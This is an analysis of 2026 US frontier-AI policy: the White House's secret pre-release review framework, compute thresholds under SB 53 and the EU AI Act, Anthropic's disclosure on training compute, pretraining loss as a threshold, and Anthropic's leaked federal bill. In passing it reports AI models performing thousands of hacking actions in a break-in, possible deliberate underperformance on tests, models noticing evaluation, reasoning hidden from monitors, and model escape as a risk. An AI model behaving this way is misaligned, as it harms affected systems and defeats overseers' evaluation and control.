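OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26. Instead, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media. Neither he nor the company gave the government's reason in the statements that the Center for American Progress quotes.

OpenAI had told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and also told it which partners were taking part. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, says the government vetted the partners. OpenAI said it went along with the request as the best way to reach wider access, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light"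 for a broad launch.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around August 1 and went over it with selected companies at the White House on August 4. According to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part. Uninvited companies did not learn what the framework contained, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

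People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration review the model. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

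This definition differs from the order's in two ways. First, whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on its rivals, whereas the order calls for a threshold based on hacking ability. A model could pass the order's threshold and still fall outside the framework because a better one exists. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced models will probably be left out.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, though the order does not require this. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so a review before release matters more. Including open models could cover those released by American developers, though a voluntary American framework would do little about Chinese ones. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework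 "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Officials may add open models later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

At the August meetings, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves out early prototypes. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, The Daily Signal reported, starting the day after news of the green light for GPT-5.6. A review of GPT-5.6 as a product would not have examined the unreleased research model that also took part, or the security of OpenAI's test environment.

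### The refusal to release records

In August, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, and it sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains the group's view that the administration is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products.

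The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it listed 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small news site, describes the list:

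| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

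The messages list the partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The administration said it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so the government seems to have obtained information about customers as well as models. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release, which means officials were already clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

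The national security claim is more plausible for the test than for the framework. The order calls for only the benchmarking process to be classified. In August, according to Protect Democracy, an unnamed White House official defended keeping the framework private by arguing that the administration did not have to share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. That implies the framework was not classified at the time, yet according to the October letter, disclosing the withheld information could cause "grave damage to national security".

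The administration identified only one record on the legal basis, the draft executive order from May. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the documents.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to King & Spalding, the White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

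Critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that no single step did this. But it argues that the government now sets the standards, decides who gets a model early and tells companies when they can release it to everyone else, and that the threat of export controls gives companies a strong reason to agree. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

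Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory system without authority from an existing or new statute, and expects that courts would quickly block an attempt. However, courts have little to block when a company agrees to a government request. The Commerce Department also claimed existing authority when it acted against Anthropic.

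The Center for American Progress calls that action a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. Legally, it probably was not one, because the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not restrict export controls. This narrow scope also means the disclaimer gives companies little protection.

The claim that the government punishes companies for refusing its requests has less support. The think tank's clearest example of a refusal is Anthropic's earlier contract dispute with the Defense Department, and the think tank gives no evidence that Anthropic had refused a request to hold back Fable 5. OpenAI's decision to change a planned launch does not prove that the company felt threatened, though it came only two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

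"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to the leading companies in June and July. OpenAI waited for the government's approval before a broad launch, and Anthropic could not sell its best models until the government relented. But an ordinary licensing system has published standards, written decisions and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Even the Center for American Progress, which mainly objects to the lack of rules and oversight, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

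### The trade-off of a secret threshold

Keeping a capability test secret has some advantages. A company can stop training just short of a published compute threshold, but it can't easily aim just below an unknown score on a test it hasn't seen. Developers also can't train a model on secret test questions. But Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that even a classified capability test should serve only as a first screen, alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

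Stopping companies from designing around the threshold matters less in a voluntary system, because they can simply decline a review. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company that submits several models may therefore learn roughly where the threshold is, while smaller developers and the public still don't know.

Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to plan. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, but without seeing the framework it does not know what a review involves or what would count against the model. This kind of uncertainty had some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Even short delays are disruptive. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI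 waited 12 days between its limited release and the reported approval.

The most serious problem is that nobody outside the process can check whether the government treats companies equally. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access to models that were already on sale, but only asked OpenAI to limit a release. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The government may have had good reasons for treating the companies differently, such as a specific danger in Anthropic's models, but without published criteria or reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that the court dispute influenced the decision.

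The government could fix much of this by publishing the review procedure, the rules for choosing trusted partners and, after release, the names of the models it had found to be covered, while keeping the test questions and passing score classified. Companies could then plan for a review, and the public could at least see which models had been through one.

The secrecy affects state policy too. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider federal thresholds when it reviews the state's definition of a frontier model. The executive order contains no definition, and the framework's is known only from leaks.

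## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A Claude model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without legally counting as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois.

### What Anthropic disclosed

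Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, mentioned in a 2026 post that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is about a different measure, pretraining loss, and replies to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for slowing AI development. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on X. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models had used considerably less than 10^26 operations. AI companies usually keep these figures from competitors. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage but thought the issue mattered more.

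EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that four days earlier Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had said leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 operations. He could still be right about other companies' models, or about Anthropic's largest.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that because Anthropic said only "most," its statement would be true even if its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that they had, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that several earlier Opus models had not.

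SB 53 counts post-training, so a figure for the first training run alone would not show whether a model is above California's threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the post Nesov was replying to, says that McCandlish confirmed on X that his figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This account is secondhand but plausible, since McCandlish was discussing the legal threshold. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

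Nesov's estimates for the Opus 4 models show how little outsiders can tell. Nesov based them partly on Anthropic's prices and the profit it probably makes on each query, then revised them after the disclosure. The last two rows use the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
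| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov reconciled the smaller model with the same prices mainly by assuming that Anthropic's chips run at a lower share of their full speed. Outsiders cannot check this assumption, and changing it can move an estimate based on the same public evidence from three times California's threshold to three quarters of it.

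The disclosure was less surprising for older models. In March 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic added that future models would be "much bigger". Some may have been, but most of its 2026 models still used fewer than 10^26 operations.

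### SB 53 and a model at 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then releases a separate Claude-like model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, including all post-training. The larger model makes the company a large frontier developer, but the smaller one is still not a frontier model.

| Document or duty | Does SB 53 require it? |
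|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, for the company's frontier models; it does not have to cover the smaller model |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, for the larger model only |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes, but only for incidents involving a frontier model |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, for the company |
| Transparency report on the smaller model | No |
| System card for the smaller model | No |

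Anthropic would probably still publish a safety report for a Claude model trained below 10^26 operations, because its system cards and Risk Reports have no minimum amount of compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic also published figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

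These documents are voluntary for the smaller model. California probably could not penalize Anthropic for leaving out a system card. It would also have difficulty enforcing a promise about the smaller model, even one in Anthropic's framework, because SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models. The broader July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a transparency report for the smaller model.

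A company that had trained only the smaller model would not be a frontier developer under California law, whatever its revenue. The state would not require a framework, incident reports or a transparency report from it, even if its model were the best in the world. Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, even if it set no limit on the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the most detailed press account of his post.

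The EU would treat the smaller model as a systemic-risk model, because its 6 × 10^25 training operations are six times the EU's threshold. However, the company might not have to publish its safety results.

How the company made the smaller model also matters in California. If it had continued training the larger model to make the smaller one, the larger model's 2 × 10^26 operations would count toward the total, and the smaller model would probably need a transparency report. If it had instead trained a new model on the larger model's answers, those 2 × 10^26 operations would apparently not count.

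### What compute totals leave out

Compute was a better proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. In a joint article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI explains that the first training run then accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's total training compute, and that more compute fairly reliably meant a better model. Companies have since improved models with several methods that add little to this total or don't count toward it.

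The simplest way to match a model with less compute is to use a better algorithm. Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 get the same result from about a third of the compute. If Fable 5, released in June, took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, a developer could now match it with about 10^26, which is California's threshold.

Economists don't know how fast such gains are occurring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether AI research could accelerate without more compute or more human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all other factors combined, and Tadepalli called for better data on frontier models. Training compute totals for each Claude model would have helped, but Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit for most of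 them.

The size of a gain can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but three quarters at 10^25. A legislature that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year to keep up with better algorithms would therefore be too strict with some developers and too lenient with others.

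Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially with little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's first run. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute to extend the first run would have barely changed the scores. Part of the improvement came from o1's longer reasoning before it answered, and a training total doesn't include the compute used for that.

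DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, is a clearer example because its developer tested it throughout training. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the first training run.

California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that uses more of it may cross the threshold. If a model's first run used 6 × 10^25 operations and its reinforcement learning used 10% of that, the total is 6.6 × 10^25. The developer's next model would reach 1.2 × 10^26 with the same first run and ten times as much reinforcement learning.

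Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote its article. That pace could not last long, but it makes Anthropic's disclosure more striking if the totals include reinforcement learning.

Developers can also spend compute on other models that help train the new one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and producing synthetic data took about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers unusually high. Reinforcement learning often needs separate reward models to grade the answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

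| Source of improvement | Counted in California? | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No, they reduce the total | No, they reduce the total |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Training the large model used for distillation | Apparently not | No |
| Generating synthetic data | Unclear | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Reward models | Unclear | No |
| Longer thinking and tools when people use the model | No | No |

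Regulators could close some of these gaps by counting more operations, but that would not necessarily make the total a better guide to capability. An operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than one used in the first training run, and nobody knows how to weight the different kinds. Counting the large model's training in distillation, as Curl suggested, would create another problem. One large model can help train dozens of small ones, and if its full compute counted toward each, even a tiny model could exceed the threshold.

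No rule about training can cover the last row of the table. Without any more training, OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming by giving it tools and an environment to work in.

Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, largely for the reasons that Heim and Koessler gave. It also expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that expectation, though it would still hold if Fable and Mythos were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore be a better indicator of its position than the compute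 used for any one of its models.

### Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers, have published the figures needed to estimate the compute for their best-known models of 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

R1-Zero started from V3, so adding a fifth to V3's total for reinforcement learning gives about 3.9 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations before post-training. All three models are below half the EU's threshold and below 4% of California's.

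Chinese developers have released much stronger models since V3, but how much compute they used is uncertain. A model would need about three times V3's compute to cross the EU's threshold and 30 times to cross California's. A leading Chinese model of late 2026 could easily have crossed the EU's threshold. Crossing California's seems less likely now that Anthropic has said most of its own models stayed below 10^26 operations. But McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese model that matches one of these Claude models may have needed more compute.

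A low total says little about how safe these models are, as the US government's tests of DeepSeek's models showed.

### Pretraining loss as a replacement

If better algorithms make compute misleading, a regulator could instead measure what the training achieved. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training run, so lower is better. For a test text of N tokens, it is usually:

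loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often convert the loss into "perplexity", which would be 2 here, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI companies use such figures to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. His proposal was about slowing development, but a law could also use loss figures to decide which models need a safety report.

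Loss has advantages over compute for that purpose. It takes better algorithms and data into account, so two models with the same loss get the same treatment even if one used half the compute. It also stays useful as models improve, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly every question right. Developers also know the loss before reinforcement learning begins, in time to add safeguards to the rest of the training.

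Kaplan answered with figures for both companies' models. The table compares these figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reported most of the numbers. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. It therefore makes sense to compare losses only within a company.

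| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the score rose by 10.5 points from the first to the last, more than it rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in 2026. Under a novelty threshold based on loss, all three would have counted as the same model.

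The OpenAI figures are worse for the proposal. If a law had required a safety report for any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have needed one, but o3, which scored 12 points higher, would not have. Reinforcement learning explains most of the difference, because developers apply it after they measure the loss. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss may be capable too. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore err mainly by missing capable models.

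Loss and capability scores tracked each other more closely in 2026. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 as the score rose from 169.9 to 179.4, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225 and 186.3. But an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, while its gains on the capability index had not sped up similarly. A regulator could not rely on a fixed conversion between loss and capability.

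These figures also complicate an older criticism of compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs would keep producing better models, just as that approach seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning. Companies did turn to reasoning, but pretraining also kept improving, and at Anthropic much of that improvement came without the compute that the laws count.

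### How companies could game loss

A company could easily make its loss worse on purpose. During the first run, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the loss usually drops as they do. A company could keep the rate high until after the official measurement. It could also train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, use test text formatted differently from the training text, or move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the measurement. Kaplan argues that changes like these need not make the finished model any worse.

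Customers wouldn't notice if a company faked a model's pretraining loss, because nobody buys a model for that. A low score on a capability index is harder to fake, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie by testing the product. This argument is persuasive for models on sale, but an auditor would need special access to test a model that stays inside the company. A model might also underperform on purpose.

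Kaplan worries that once a limit exists, ordinary engineering decisions will start to favor whatever looks better on the official measure, even if companies don't cheat. A strict limit on loss might also push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehavior scores for the four Claude 5.5 and 5.2 models fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it. A duty to publish a report would give companies much less incentive to game the measure than a limit on development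 would, but a company with something to hide could still use the same tricks.

A capability index would at least rank o3 above GPT-4.5, but it has other problems. Like any test result, the score comes too late to trigger a duty about how to train the model. It also depends on how developers run the tests. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is weak evidence that it is more capable. A single score for general ability could also miss a specialised biology model.

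The index also shows little about why models improve. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Many people attribute this to AI's help with research, but the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The cause matters if a safety rule uses compute to predict ability, because reinforcement learning adds to the compute count and better research ideas don't. It doesn't matter if the rule depends only on what a model can do.

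### Efficiency or evasion

There is no public evidence, such as an internal message, a changed training plan or a whistleblower's account, that any developer has deliberately kept a training run below a legal threshold. The worry that companies would stop just short of 10^26 operations is still reasonable.

It seems unlikely that Anthropic kept models below 10^26 operations to avoid documentation requirements, since it already publishes system cards. It disclosed the gap in coverage itself, and since June it has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, months before SB 53 became law.

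A company avoiding the law would want to train its models with as close to 10^26 operations as it safely could, because using fewer would reduce performance for no legal benefit. McCandlish said that some models used much less, which is further evidence that Anthropic needed less compute. Without the totals, though, outsiders cannot check whether the other models cluster just below the threshold.

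Anthropic has deliberately delayed a training run, but its reason was to work on security and alignment. In late November it announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first run of its next frontier model. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times California's threshold. If that is roughly right, the model will need a transparency report when Anthropic deploys it.

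A developer can stay below 10^26 operations by training efficiently or by evading the threshold, and a regulator cannot tell which from the total alone. The regulator could tell from training plans, especially if the company had cut a run short after its lawyers calculated the total, or had moved work into a separate model whose compute does not count. Illinois's auditors will be able to see such records at large frontier developers from 2028.

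## The proposed federal line at 10^25 and the alternatives to it

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked Congress for a law that would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's. A draft bill based on the proposal leaked in October. Safety advocates objected that it would make dangerous models too hard to block, and David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, said it would burden startups.

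### What Anthropic proposed in June

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Nine months later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer that meets two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

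California's heavier duties depend on a company's total revenue, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI and add research spending as an alternative. The table applies both tests to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest model | Total revenue | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? | Heavier duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 million | $40 million | $300 million | No | No |
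| Startup with rich investors | 3 × 10^26 | $10 million | $10 million | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| AI coding company | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $600 million | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Retailer | 2 × 10^26 | $50 billion | $20 million | $200 million | No | Yes |

Anthropic's test deals better with the second company, which could train one of the world's largest models before it has many customers. But Anthropic does not define "AI-derived revenue". The retailer might have to count sales that came from an AI recommendation, which could easily exceed $500 million.

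A covered developer would have to produce several documents:

| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, with a yearly certificate that the company has followed it |
| Risk report | At least every six months |
| System card | On general release of a covered model that is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones in any of four risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability |
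| Independent review of the latest risk report | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to a government agency |

The four risk areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The system card rule is a novelty threshold that might not have settled the dispute over GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have argued that o1 was already more capable in the four areas. In that case, it would have had to publish a card only if GPT-4.1's safeguards were materially weaker than o1's, which outsiders could not easily have checked without a card. Google would have had to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, if the model met the capability condition, because anyone could use it from that day. A preview for selected partners, like the first release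 of GPT-5.6, would not need one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the proposed rules to models above 10^25 operations. But the risk reports would cover every model a developer offers to outsiders, so they would include a distilled model below the threshold.

Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's. One difference is that a company would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would still have been reportable only if it met the disputed condition about deception.

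### The leaked bill and the power to block a model

Politico published the draft on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026), so the draft presumably uses the same company-size test.

Most of the criticism was about when the government could stop a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would require the model to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

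These conditions are narrower than the options Anthropic listed in June. One option would have let an agency stop a developer from deploying more models until it published a missing system card or risk report. The leaked draft apparently dropped this penalty, which would have given companies a much stronger reason than a fine to publish on time.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports several objections:

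- The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but not how leaving the model available might harm people.
- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
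- The bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The objection about the court is convincing, because a judge who must weigh only one side's harms will tend to favor that side. The damage figures are easier to defend. California uses the same ones to decide which incidents companies must report, and it makes sense to require more danger before taking a product off the market than before asking for a report. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle, because a test can show that a model could help with a biological weapon, but not that anyone is about to use it that way.

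Overriding the state laws could also reduce documentation. California requires the small startup in the table above to publish a transparency report with basic facts, because its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's proposal does not cover the startup, so if the federal law overrode state disclosure rules for every developer, the startup would no longer have to publish anything.

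Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He was less definite about blocking. He said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" but defended a meaningful standard of proof, and compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace safety. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage figures.

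Mowshowitz replied that in workplace safety cases the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue the case in court soon afterward. That would suit cases where the harm can't be undone, but it would also make it more likely that a developer has to withdraw a model without learning the specific concern, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Requiring the government to give its reasons in court within a few days would reduce that risk.

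The critics' preferred bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. It includes standards and licensing for evaluators. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, adds that the bill would create a public register of large frontier developers and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Companies would have to report three of the four kinds of incident even if no harm had occurred.

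*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not qualify. Anthropic's proposal therefore covers more of the leading models, though the FRONTIER Act is stricter about evaluators.

### Sacks's objections

Sacks attacked the draft the day after it leaked. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30. His argument has four premises:

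1. Leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, so 10^25 is far below the frontier.
2. Training gets cheaper, so more companies will be able to pass 10^25.
3. The law will therefore eventually cover startups.
4. Rich laboratories can absorb the cost of complying more easily than startups can.

The first premise is true of a few models at most. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth of the compute in Sacks's figure, so a threshold close to 10^27 would exclude them. But Sacks is right that many models above 10^25 are far from the frontier, as Kumar and Manning's forecast also suggests.

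The second premise is sound. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded startup could already afford. If compute were the only test, the law would cover more small companies every year.

The third premise does not hold, because Anthropic's proposal also has a size test, which includes a $1 billion spending limit and a revenue limit. If each run cost $7 million, a startup could train a new model of 10^25 operations every week for a year and spend $364 million on those runs. Cheaper training makes it easier to pass the compute threshold, but it also lets a startup train more before it reaches the spending limit. The revenue limit would also rise with inflation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* judged that the combined test captured only a few companies.

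Sacks could reply that successful startups grow. The AI coding company in the table could have been tiny two years earlier, and the law would cover it even though its model is well behind the best. That complaint is reasonable, but it would apply only to a few fast-growing companies, a small part of Silicon Valley.

The fourth premise is true of any duty with a fixed cost. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. The size test protects the companies that would bear the heaviest burden, though it still favors the largest developers over those just above the limit. EconoTimes reports that Sacks was also worried about independent developers. The June proposal would not apply to them unless they earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

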